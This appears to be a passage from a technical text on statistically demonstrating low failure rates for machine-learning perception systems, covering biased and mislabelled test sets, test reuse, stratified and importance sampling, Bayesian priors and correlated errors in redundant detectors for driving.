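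A small random sample can also expose bias in a larger set. Suppose the larger set gives a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, but the detector misses nine signs in a random sample of 3,000. If the rate were correct, nine or more misses would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 such samples. The team can compare the two sets by time of day, weather, country and camera. A mismatch suggests bias, but a close match is only weak evidence against it if the detector's failures depend on something nobody recorded.

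If the team knows how the test set differs from real use, it can weight the results. Suppose a tenth of real stop signs appear at night, but only 600 of 30,000 test images show night scenes. The detector misses six of these and 15 of the 29,400 daytime signs. Its raw miss rate is 0.7 in 1,000, which looks good enough. The night rate is 1 in 100 and the day rate about 0.51 in 1,000, so the weighted rate is

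0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.00051 = 0.00146

The detector therefore misses about 1.5 signs in 1,000 and does not meet its target. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because each night image counts about five times as much as a day image. By the usual survey formula, the 30,000 weighted images give the same precision as about 22,600 equally weighted ones.

Goldman and Tsotsos list the assumptions behind such weights. The recorded features, here day and night, must account for every difference in how likely an image is to be included. Every kind of image must also have some chance of inclusion, because weighting can't supply conditions absent from the test set. If all 600 night images come from well-lit streets, weighting gives those streets more influence but doesn't represent dark roads. The team also needs a reliable outside source for the share of night driving. Meng adds that weights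 rarely reduce the correlation to the level of a random sample, so in a very large set the remaining bias may outweigh the random error.

### Wrong labels

Some apparent failures are mistakes by the person who labelled the image. If 0.1% of 30,000 labels are wrong and the detector is right on those images, the test records about 30 false failures. The stop-sign claim allows at most 20 misses in 30,000 images at 95% confidence, so a detector that never misses a sign would usually fail the test.

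To correct this, the team can have several people recheck every apparent failure. If three reviewers each check 30 images, that adds only 90 labels. The team should set the review rules in advance and hide the detector's answer from the reviewers, who might otherwise be tempted to excuse it.

Wrong labels can also hide real failures, and checking the apparent failures won't reveal the hidden ones. If a labeller overlooks a faded stop sign, the image never enters the stop-sign test, so the detector can't fail on it. Suppose labellers overlook 60 signs for every 30,000 they find, and the detector misses all 60. It could then have a perfect test result and still miss about 2 signs in 1,000. Such shared mistakes are likely when the same people labelled the training images, because the detector may have learned to miss the kinds of signs they overlooked. They are also likely if the labels came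 from another model.

Relabelling random images is a slow way to find overlooked signs. If 1 road image in 1,000 contains a stop sign and labellers overlook 1 sign in 1,000, there is one overlooked sign per million images. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, reviewers would have to recheck about 3 million images and find no overlooked signs. With an accurate map of sign locations, they could instead check whether the labellers had found the signs at 2,995 random locations. In medicine, a biopsy or a later diagnosis can be used to check scan labels in the same way.

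Labelling every image twice doubles the cost, and a third person has to settle disagreements. If each labeller makes independent mistakes on 1% of 30,000 images, the first two disagree on about 600. Double labelling helps less when labellers make the same mistakes. If two labellers each overlook 1 sign in 100 independently, both overlook the same sign only 1 time in 10,000. If half the signs each labeller overlooks are so faded that everyone overlooks them, the pair still overlooks about 1 in 200.

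Label error rates in public test sets are much higher than 0.1%. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used software to find suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and asked people to check them. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, and about 6% for the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing. At 6%, a set of 30,000 images would contain 1,800 wrong labels.

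Language-model tests have the same problem. Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from 15 popular test sets to remove wrong and ambiguous answers. Leading models still failed on some simple tasks, including primary-school maths. Label errors had obscured these failures, because people could dismiss a model's last few mistakes as faults in the test. None of these sets was made for a safety claim, and a manufacturer can label more carefully, but a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 needs far better labels than ordinary research collections have.

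### Using the same test set again

When a team uses one test to choose among versions of a detector, a bad version has more chances to pass, and the measured miss rate of the chosen version tends to be too low. Suppose 20 versions all have a true miss rate of 1 sign in 1,000. On 30,000 images, each version misses 30 signs on average, typically give or take five or six by chance. If the versions' misses are unrelated, the best version will miss only about 20 signs, and the team will measure a miss rate of about 0.7 in 1,000.

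The best-known study of this effect is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Researchers had compared models for years on the same images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Recht and colleagues made new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 11 to 14 percentage points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

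Reuse was probably not the main cause. The models kept nearly the same ranking on the new test images, and gains on the old images came with equal or larger gains on the new ones. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old images, later improvements should have largely disappeared on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explained much of the drop in ImageNet accuracy. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of people who agreed that an image fitted its label. They asked only a few people about each image, so some images scored well by luck and were harder than they seemed. Correcting for this left about 3.6 of the 11.7 percentage points unexplained.

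Goldman and Tsotsos cite the replication as evidence that test sets are biased. The later analysis makes it weaker evidence against the original ImageNet images, but shows how easily a careful team can make a test set harder by accident. Even the unexplained 3.6 points are large for a safety claim, since they amount to 36 errors in 1,000 and the stop-sign claim allows only one. Years of reuse seem to have done little harm to the ranking of ImageNet models, but a much smaller effect could determine whether a detector meets its target.

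A team that can't get new images for the chosen version can divide the permitted 5% risk among the versions, as it would among repeated checks of one version. Statisticians call this a Bonferroni correction. For 20 versions, each test may pass a bad detector only 0.25% of the time, so the smallest clean test only about doubles, from 2,995 images to 5,989. The team must set the number of versions in advance.

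Separate test sets for every model cost more. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) considers cars with several perception models that check one another, where engineers must support a claim about each. With k models, a separate test set for each and a Bonferroni correction, the total amount of test data grows by a factor of

k × (1 − ln k / ln α)

For two models at 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the factor is 2.46.

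The Bonferroni correction fails if developers use the test results to build the next version. One safeguard is for an independent tester to tell them only whether each version passed, and to stop testing once one does. Until then, the developers learn only that each version failed, so the correction for the planned number of versions remains valid.

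## Dividing labels among operating conditions and likely failures

Even a random test set with perfect labels measures only an average failure rate. If 0.1% of stop signs are half covered by snow, a detector that misses all of these and no others meets a target of 1 in 500, yet it might miss most of the signs in one town on a snowy day. The smallest test for that target uses 1,497 images and has a 22% chance of including no snow-covered signs.

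In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) found a similar gap in a detector trained on BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 driving images. They counted how many people it detected in about 10,000 other images from the collection.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Share found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
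| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 22.7% |

The 22 people in fog make up less than 0.1% of the total. If the detector had missed all of them, the overall share would have fallen only from 65.32% to 65.30%.

Figures from Herd and colleagues suggest that recall (the share of people found) is inadequate in fog at dawn or dusk, although their paper lists this among the situations where recall "appears adequate but uncertainty remains high". If the 22 results are independent, the detector finds at most about 42% of people in such fog, at 95% confidence. The results may not be independent, because several of the people may have been in the same image, so the recommendation to test more or restrict use in fog is sensible.

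CUBICS counts successes and failures separately for each situation and weights the results by how often each situation occurs. If a car estimates an 80% chance that it is raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather. Each situation starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which prevents extreme estimates from tiny samples. For example, the test images of foggy nights contained only one truck, which the detector missed, and CUBICS estimates that the detector finds one third of trucks in those conditions instead of none.

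The method depends on assigning each result to the right situation. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some clear-day results into the fog group, the estimate for fog rose noticeably because that group had few results of its own.

### The cost of separate claims

A manufacturer that wants to claim at most 1 miss in 1,000 in each of twenty conditions, with 95% confidence in each claim, needs 2,995 images per condition, or 59,900 in all. The model must miss none of them. Confidence that all twenty claims hold is lower, because each test is another chance to pass by luck. Raising that confidence to 95% with a Bonferroni correction takes 5,989 images per condition, or 119,780 in all, again without a miss.

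The manufacturer can avoid this correction by deciding in advance to make all twenty claims or none. It would then make a false claim only if the detector passed in a condition where it is too unreliable, which happens at most 5% of the time. The correction is necessary if the manufacturer may drop the conditions in which the detector fails and keep the rest.

A good detector would seldom pass all twenty tests if no misses were allowed. One that misses 1 sign in 10,000 in every condition has a 74% chance of passing a single test of 2,995 images, but only a 0.25% chance of passing all twenty. Without the Bonferroni correction, allowing three misses per condition raises the chance of passing all twenty to about 85% and the total number of images to 155,040.

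Setting a looser target for a rare condition requires fewer labelled examples. If a condition accounts for 1% of signs and the detector misses 1 in 100 of those signs, this adds only 0.1 misses per 1,000 signs to the overall average. A test of 299 images can support a limit of 1 miss in 100. But people who often drive in that condition would bear more of the risk.

### Combinations of conditions

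The number of conditions grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with four levels each (four kinds of weather, four distances and so on) make 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At 2,995 images per combination, the test would need about 3.1 billion images.

Engineers can shorten the list by removing impossible combinations and merging levels that look the same in the camera image. They can then prioritise combinations that are common, that would make a miss especially dangerous, or that the model is likely to get wrong. The model may do badly on combinations that are missing or rare in its training data. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, warn that even a representative training set may contain too few safety-critical cases, because these are often rare. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial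 Interaction Testing* (2022) measures such gaps by the share of combinations in the test data that never appear in the training data.

Another approach is to test every combination of a few factors at a time. The "t-way combinatorial coverage" of a dataset is

number of t-way combinations in the data / number of valid t-way combinations

Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 720 pairs of levels. A set of images that contains 648 of them has two-way coverage of 90%. Each image contains 45 pairs of levels, so a few dozen well-chosen images, which testers call a covering array, can contain all 720.

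The idea comes from testing ordinary software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of software failures, but warns that some faults may appear only when more inputs combine. Coverage may also help in choosing training data. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites an earlier study in which a dataset with greater coverage produced a better model. However, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised applications of coverage to deep learning.

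High coverage doesn't establish a low failure rate. In an ordinary program, a fault that depends on two settings will often appear every time they occur together, so one test finds it. But a detector might miss 1 sign in 100 on foggy nights, and a single foggy-night image would then reveal the problem only 1% of the time. Full two-way coverage may include just one image for a given pair of conditions. At 95% confidence, one success shows only that the failure rate is at most 95%.

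More images per pair can support a claim about each pair. A balanced design with 64 combinations of the ten factors contains every pair four times. If the team collects 75 independent images of each combination, it has 4,800 images, including 300 of every pair. If the detector misses none of them, the team can claim a miss rate of at most 1 in 100 for any given pair. But this rate averages over the design's mix of the other eight factors. If foggy nights are usually wet but only a quarter of the design's foggy-night images are, the detector may do worse on the road. More than a million of the full combinations also remain untested.

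### Measuring completeness and representativeness

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, commissioned the MLEAP project partly to find out how developers could check their data. A dataset is complete if it covers all the intended operating conditions, and representative if it contains them in realistic proportions. The MLEAP Consortium reviewed more than 80 references for *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) and tried many of the methods they described. Several were useful, but none measured completeness or representativeness directly, and all needed expert interpretation.

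The results of some methods reflected the model more than the data. The researchers used Cleanlab to look for unusual or wrongly labelled images in a collection of handwritten digits. With a 97% accurate classifier, it found some odd or ambiguous digits, but with a 75% accurate one, it flagged many that any person could read.

The researchers also measured neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose response to an input exceeds a chosen threshold. Two sets of digits gave almost identical results, which the consortium took as a sign that neither set was incomplete or unrepresentative. But both sets came from the same collection, so they could easily share gaps.

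Comparing the data with outside statistics was more direct, but the result depended on which statistics were used. Women's voices made up 25% of the samples in a set of air traffic recordings. The MLEAP Consortium judged this unrepresentative because women are 4.9% of all pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance technicians. However, women's voices made up 5.6% of the pilot samples, close to women's share of pilots worldwide. The consortium found no suitable statistics for accents.

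The choice of categories also caused problems. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the researchers divided distances between aircraft into four risk bands. About 95% of the 94 million data points fell into the "safe" band, and none fell into the band from 1,001 to 2,000 feet. The researchers concluded that the bands were poor but kept them for the demonstration, because bands fitted to the data could no longer be used to check it.

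The consortium points out that an objective measure would require knowing every real condition and how often it occurs. It also says the two goals conflict, because a model needs extra examples of rare cases to learn them, but adding these makes the dataset less representative. For a safety claim, a team can resolve the conflict by adding rare cases to the training set and drawing the test set at random.

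### Conditions that never appeared

A random sample gives some information about the conditions it lacks. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is

probability that the next example shows a new condition ≈ conditions seen exactly once / number of examples

Suppose reviewers sort 1,000 random stop-sign images into 40 conditions, and 12 of these conditions appear in only one image each. The estimated probability that the next image will show a new condition is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This is the chance that an image picked at random from the 1,000 shows a condition found in none of the other 999.

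Separate claims for each of the manufacturer's 40 conditions would leave out the roughly 1.2% of signs that fall outside all of them. Counting all of those signs as misses would put the overall miss rate at about 12 times the target of 1 in 1,000. A clean random test avoids this problem for the average rate because it covers unlisted conditions too.

The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide the conditions. If they used all million combinations of ten factors, almost every image might show a unique combination, and the estimate would be close to 100%. The estimate is also only a total, so the 1.2% could consist of a dozen conditions that each occur once in 1,000 images, or of hundreds that are much rarer.

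Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, instead limit the probability of the most common condition that has not appeared. If there are M possible conditions and n random examples, the simplest upper bound is

ln(M/α) / n

where α is 1 minus the confidence level. A condition with probability ε is absent from all n examples with probability of about e^(−nε). With M conditions, the chance that any condition at least this common is absent is at most about M times as large. Setting M × e^(−nε) equal to α and solving for ε gives the bound.

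For 720 pairs of levels and 3,000 random images, the bound is ln(14,400)/3,000, or 0.32%. The team can say, at 95% confidence, that any pair missing from the images occurs in at most 0.32% of real cases. For a single pair chosen in advance, the limit would be 0.1%. To reach 0.1% for all 720 pairs, the team needs about 9,600 images.

Replacing M with the number of pairs still missing would be wrong, because the team learns which pairs are missing only from the data. Colombi and colleagues offer a sharper bound that gives less weight to conditions that appear often in the sample. They also prove that if the number of possible conditions has no limit, no useful bound can depend on the sample size alone, so their bound for that case also uses the average number of conditions per example. Applied to cancer mutations, that bound shows that any mutation not yet seen occurs in fewer than 5% of patients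 with the cancer in question, with a limit close to 1% for breast cancer.

Colombi and colleagues suggest collecting examples until the bound falls below a chosen limit. With the simple formula, the team knows in advance how many examples it needs. With the sharper bounds, the stopping point depends on the data, and a bound that is valid for a fixed sample size may not hold in that case. In simulations, however, their rules kept the risk at the intended level.

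### Sampling where failures are likely

A team can often measure the average failure rate with fewer labels by giving more of them to difficult conditions. In stratified sampling, it divides the demands into groups, tests each group separately, and weights each measured rate by the group's share of real use. The best number of labels for a group is proportional to

share of real use × √(p(1 − p))

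where p is the failure rate in that group. Suppose a tenth of stop signs appear at night, and the detector misses 1 in 100 of these and 1 in 2,000 by day. The team should then take about a third of its images at night. This gives the same precision as a simple random sample with 38% fewer labels. Keeping night images at a tenth of the sample would save less than 1%. The team has to guess the rates beforehand, but a bad guess only makes the estimate less precise.

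Importance sampling applies the same idea to any choice of test inputs. The team picks inputs with probabilities q instead of their real probabilities p, and gives each result a weight of p/q:

estimated failure rate = sum of the weights of all failures / number of tests

In this example, the team suspects that snow causes most misses and devotes half of a 2,000-image test to snowy signs.

| | Snowy signs | Other signs |
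| --- | --- | --- |
| Share on the road | 1% | 99% |
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each miss | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True miss rate | 5% | 0.01% |
| Expected misses | 50 | 0.1 |
| Expected weighted misses | 1.0 | 0.198 |

The expected weighted misses add up to 1.198, and dividing by 2,000 gives the true overall rate of about 0.6 in 1,000. The variance of a single weighted result is the average of its square minus the square of the true rate. Here it is 0.00021, compared with 0.00060 for a random image, so importance sampling needs about a third as many images as random sampling for the same precision.

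About 95% of the remaining variance comes from the other signs. One miss among them adds about 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, twice as much as all 50 snowy misses together. Most of the time there will be no such miss, and the estimate will be about 0.5 in 1,000, with a usual margin of error of only 0.14 in 1,000. This result doesn't establish the claimed rate of 1 in 1,000, because 1,000 other signs without a miss are too few to rule out a higher miss rate among them. With exact bounds for both groups, the test only supports a claim that the overall rate is at most about 4.3 in 1,000.

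An unsuspected weakness in the detector can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the detector also misses every sign in front of a low sun, and that such signs make up 0.2% of the total. The true miss rate is then about 2.6 in 1,000. The test has a 13% chance of containing no low-sun image, in which case the estimate is usually about 0.5 in 1,000. If the team used 1,900 snowy images and only 100 others, that chance would rise to 82%. In most of the remaining tests, a single low-sun miss would add about 10 in 1,000 to the estimate. The estimate would still be right on average, but a single test would usually give about a fifth of the true rate.

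A team can guard against this by choosing half of its test images at random from the road and the other half from suspected problem areas. No weight can then exceed 2. If the random half contains at least 2,995 images and the detector misses none of them, that half supports the claim of 1 in 1,000 without weights.

### From accelerated driving to partial proofs

Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole driving tests in 2023. They trained simulated cars to behave normally most of the time but to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They weighted each result by how likely those manoeuvres were in ordinary traffic, and reported that tests ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The weights can correct only for events that the model of ordinary traffic includes. If that model leaves out debris on the road, the test can't measure how often debris causes a crash.

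*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) presents DiSE, a tool that reduces the sampling needed for ordinary programs by proving that some failures are impossible. DiSE divides a program's inputs into regions, tries to prove what the program does in each, and samples where it can't. If it proves that the program never fails outside a region containing a share w of all inputs, the smallest failure-free test needed to support a target failure rate τ shrinks from 3/τ runs to 3w/τ. For a target of 1 in a billion and an unproven region containing 1 in 1,000 inputs, this is 3 million runs instead of 3 billion.

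In one experiment, DiSE needed about 520 runs to decide whether a program met its target, while plain sampling reached no decision within 200,000 runs when the rate was close to the target. On 126 programs from a software verification competition, DiSE calculated 59 rates exactly, but its typical margin of error was 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for plain sampling. Plain sampling works well when the result is almost always the same.

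Such proofs are much harder for a neural network that interprets camera images. The MLEAP Consortium reports that proofs of a network's stability mostly hold only near particular inputs, unless the network has few input values. A stop-sign team therefore can't expect to prove that its detector works in all daylight images and then test only at night.

### Using predictions to save labels

Cars can record far more images than people can label. In active testing, a second model predicts how likely the detector is to fail on each unlabelled image, and the team labels likely failures more often. Weights correct for the uneven selection, as in importance sampling. Unexpected failures have a large effect here too, because if the team labels only 1 in 1,000 of the images that seem easy, each miss among them counts as 1,000 misses.

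Prediction-powered inference uses predictions for all images and a random sample of labels to correct them. For failure rates, the estimate is

share of all images flagged as failures + (overlooked failures − false flags) / number of labelled images

The flags could come from a slower program that also sees later images, taken when the car is closer to the sign. Suppose this program checks a million images of known sign locations and flags 900 misses, a rate of 0.9 in 1,000. People then label 10,000 of the images at random and find three misses that the program overlooked and one false flag. The correction adds two misses in 10,000, or 0.2 in 1,000, so the estimated miss rate is 1.1 in 1,000.

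The precision depends mainly on how often the program and the labels disagree, which is 4 times in 10,000 here. That is lower than the estimated miss rate of 11 in 10,000, so the 10,000 labels give about as much precision as 27,000 would without the program. The method works even if the program is poor, but it then saves few or no labels.

To bound the miss rate, the team can count every flagged image as a miss and use the labels to put an upper limit on the rate of misses the program overlooked. Suppose the team wants to claim a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, and the program flags 500 of a million images. At 99% confidence, the rate of flags is at most about 0.55 in 1,000, which leaves 0.45 in 1,000 for overlooked misses. About 7,200 random labelled images with no overlooked misses support that limit at 96% confidence. The two risks of error, 1% and 4%, add up to 5%,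 so the team can make the claim at 95% confidence.

Without the program, a detector that misses 1 sign in 2,000 needs a test of 19,439 labelled images to have an 82% chance of passing. But even if the program flagged nothing, the team would need about 3,000 labels to show that the program doesn't overlook too many misses.

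## Failure rates too low to show by testing alone

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails at most once in a billion demands takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. A car that encounters two stop signs an hour would have to drive for 1.5 billion hours to encounter 3 billion. A million cars that each drive an hour a day would take about four years, so a manufacturer could learn the rate from its customers' driving, but it would have to sell the cars first.

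Limits this strict can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many systems that could cause one. These figures imply about 100 million flight hours. If the fleet flew until retirement without such a failure, the manufacturer could claim only that the rate is at most 3 failures per 100 million flight hours, 30 times the limit.

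### The arguments of 1993

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and Butler and Finelli doubt that anyone can usually afford to test more than ten.

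Some engineers had hoped to extrapolate from shorter tests using a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers find and remove bugs, then predicts the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but at ten inputs a second, the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

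Littlewood and Strigini saw the same slowdown in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the testing so far had taken 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it had taken 70 times the estimate at that point. The bugs that cause the most frequent failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

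They also asked how much an observer can learn from a test without failures. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without one. If a gamma distribution with parameters a and b describes what the observer believed about the failure rate beforehand, the chance of another t hours without a failure is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

For an observer with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini set a = 1 and b = 0 in the formula, which gives t₀ / (t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so the program has an even chance of running for as long again without failing.

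The same holds for demands. With a uniform prior, the chance of n more successes after n is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), so a detector that has found 2,995 stop signs in a row has just over a 50% chance of finding the next 2,995. The Jeffreys prior gives 71%. Neither prior comes close to closing a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Strong prior knowledge could close the gap. If the observer tests for 1,000 hours without failure and wants an even chance of a million more hours without failure, b must be 999,000 when a is 1. The observer's prior belief must then be equivalent to 999,000 hours of operation without failure, and the test adds 0.1% to that.

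A good track record rarely justifies so much confidence. If all ten systems built with a company's methods have succeeded, and nothing else is known, a uniform prior on the success rate still gives an 8% chance that the next one won't. Mathematical proof can establish more, but only about a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and no such description covers every way a stop sign can look to a camera.

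Butler and Finelli's figures apply to systems that handle many inputs per second and can't be tested much faster than they run. They calculate that if a system received one input a day and a tester could check each in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall to about 1.3 years. A vision model can also process recorded images quickly, but somebody has to collect and label them, and 3 billion images from the same few drives would provide fewer than 3 billion independent tests.

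### Miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the failure-free formula to driving in 2016. American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the formula requires three divided by this rate, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 275 million miles must also pass without a death. Cars with half the death rate of human drivers would do this only 22% of the time. To give them about an 80% chance of passing, a tester would have to plan for 1.8 billion miles and allow up to 12 deaths.

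Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, use German figures for 2019. The table's last column applies the failure-free formula to their rates, treating each injury or death as a separate event.

| Outcome | Rate per billion km | Distance without one needed to match it, at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
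| Injury | 509 | 5.9 million km |
| Death, all roads | 4.0 | 750 million km |
| Death, motorways | 1.1 | 2.7 billion km |

Driverless fleets have now covered enough distance for researchers to answer questions about injury rates. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, analysed the first 56.7 million in a peer-reviewed paper published that year. Crashes with a serious injury or worse were 85% less frequent than their estimate for human drivers in the same areas, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The result still depends on the estimate for human drivers, which has to allow for unreported crashes and differences in where the cars drove. It also averages over several versions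 of the software.

The same miles provide very little evidence about deaths. At the average American rate, 127 million miles would result in about 1.4 deaths. The expected number would be 0.7 for a fleet twice as safe and 2.8 for one twice as dangerous, and any of the three could easily record one or two. Even 275 million miles would not be enough to show that a fleet was at least as safe as average unless nobody had died.

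A company could infer a lower death rate from a lower injury rate, assuming that the two fall together. This is plausible because many of the same mistakes cause both, but the only way to check it is to count deaths. Software might avoid most ordinary collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed that kills several people.

A road test has one advantage over a test on recorded images because nobody has to label a crash. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate the cost of testing the vision software alone to a standard ten times safer than human drivers. If vision errors may cause half of the permitted deaths and one image every ten metres is enough, the test needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. At €0.78 each, they would cost about €1.2 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. This is their most favourable case. They assume every image is labelled because they don't want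 to assume which situations are dangerous. A team that could justify assuming that would need far fewer labelled images.

### Adding a justified prior belief

A Bayesian calculation can give more confidence than testing alone, but it normally needs a complete prior distribution, and few engineers could defend the exact shape of one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the engineer states only one or two beliefs about the failure rate, and the calculation uses the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the least favourable answer. Bishop, Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues published an early theorem of this kind in 2011.

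Suppose an engineer believes with probability θ that the failure rate is at most ε, a design goal stricter than the target p. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

The proof finds the worst case for the claim. A test without failures is less likely at higher failure rates, so the belief θ supports the claim least if it all lies at ε, the highest rate it allows. The remaining probability lowers confidence in the claim most if it lies just above p, because those rates make a test without failures most likely when the claim is false. Putting both into Bayes' theorem gives the formula.

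The table shows how many failure-free tests are needed for a 95% probability that the claim is true, when the design goal is ten times stricter than the target.

| Belief that the design goal is met | Target of 1 in 1,000 | Target of 1 in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3,270 | 3.3 billion |
| 80% | 1,731 | 1.7 billion |
| 90% | 830 | 830 million |
| 94% | 215 | 214 million |

If an engineer is already 90% confident that the model meets its target, the stop-sign test needs 830 images instead of 2,995. For American road deaths, the required driving distance falls from 275 million miles to 76 million. But with a target of 1 failure in a billion, a team that can run only a million tests would raise its confidence from 90% to just 90.008%, so the claim would rest almost entirely on the engineer's initial belief.

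The formula also stops working after a failure. The engineer's belief covers every failure rate up to ε, including zero, and in the least favourable case the engineer believed the rate was exactly zero, which a single failure disproves. Zhao and colleagues therefore also assumed a lowest possible failure rate when they applied the method to road testing in 2019.

Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo showed in 2013 how to use a belief that a program has no faults. If an engineer gives this a 50% probability and the program has not failed so far, the chance that it handles the same number of demands again without failing is at least 83%, compared with about 50% for an uninformed observer. With a 90% belief, the chance is at least 97%. This method could suit a short program that engineers can check line by line, but not an image classifier, since even good classifiers make mistakes on ordinary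 test sets.

Gathering evidence for the prior belief may take more images than the belief saves. Starting from a uniform prior, 90% belief that a new detector meets the design goal requires eight earlier detectors from the same process, all of which met it. For the stop-sign claim, the goal would be 1 miss in 10,000. Showing this takes 29,956 images without a miss for each earlier detector, or about 240,000 in all, while the belief saves only 2,165 images on the new detector. Relying on the belief makes sense only if the manufacturer already has those results, for example from years of use. For a claim of 1 failure in a billion, each earlier detector would need 30 billion demands without a failure, so the belief would have to rest on expert judgement.

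### Redundant channels

Engineers often install two or more channels that do the same job, so that if one fails, another can still work. If two detectors each miss 1 sign in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same sign only 1 time in a million. Testing each detector takes a few thousand images, and the pair then appears to meet a target that would otherwise take 3 million images to demonstrate.

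Butler and Finelli explain why tests can't establish the independence that this calculation needs. Suppose each of several versions of a program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose they actually do so once in 10 million. A team that tested them for 100 years would probably see no joint failure, conclude that they were independent, and underestimate the failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

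Experiments with less reliable programs have found that separately written versions do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

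Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks to recognise handwritten letters and found that their errors were strongly correlated. The correlation was 0.71 for networks with the same training data and 0.58 for networks with separate data. Changing the network's design made almost no difference. On small colour photographs, using separate training data lowered the correlation only from about 0.74 to 0.65.

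Training networks under strong pressure to avoid each other's errors brought their error correlation on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. Giving the networks different views of the same object helped more. Five networks that each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle had an average error correlation of about 0.25.

If two channels have the same failure rate p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the probability that both fail is approximately

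p² + ρp

The table applies this to a target of 1 joint failure in a billion. Each channel is tested separately at 97.5% confidence, which gives at least 95% confidence for the pair if the correlation is known.

| Correlation between failures | Highest failure rate for each channel | Failure-free tests for each channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in 32,000 | 117,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 37 million |
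| 0.1 | 1 in 100 million | 369 million |
| 0.25 | 1 in 250 million | 922 million |
| 0.6 | 1 in 600 million | 2.2 billion |

At the correlations Gottschalk and colleagues measured, a second channel cuts the failure rate only by a factor of about 1.4 to 4. Their networks were small and made errors on roughly a tenth to a third of the images, so these figures may not apply to a good camera detector paired with radar. They also report correlations close to 1 on the images where the networks were most certain. Wrong labels may explain some of these high correlations, since two good networks will both give an answer that differs from a wrong label, but the result gives no reason to expect rare errors to be less correlated than common ones.

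Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation is low enough to use in the formula takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. This is because the correlation depends on how often both channels fail together, which is the rate the team was trying to avoid measuring.

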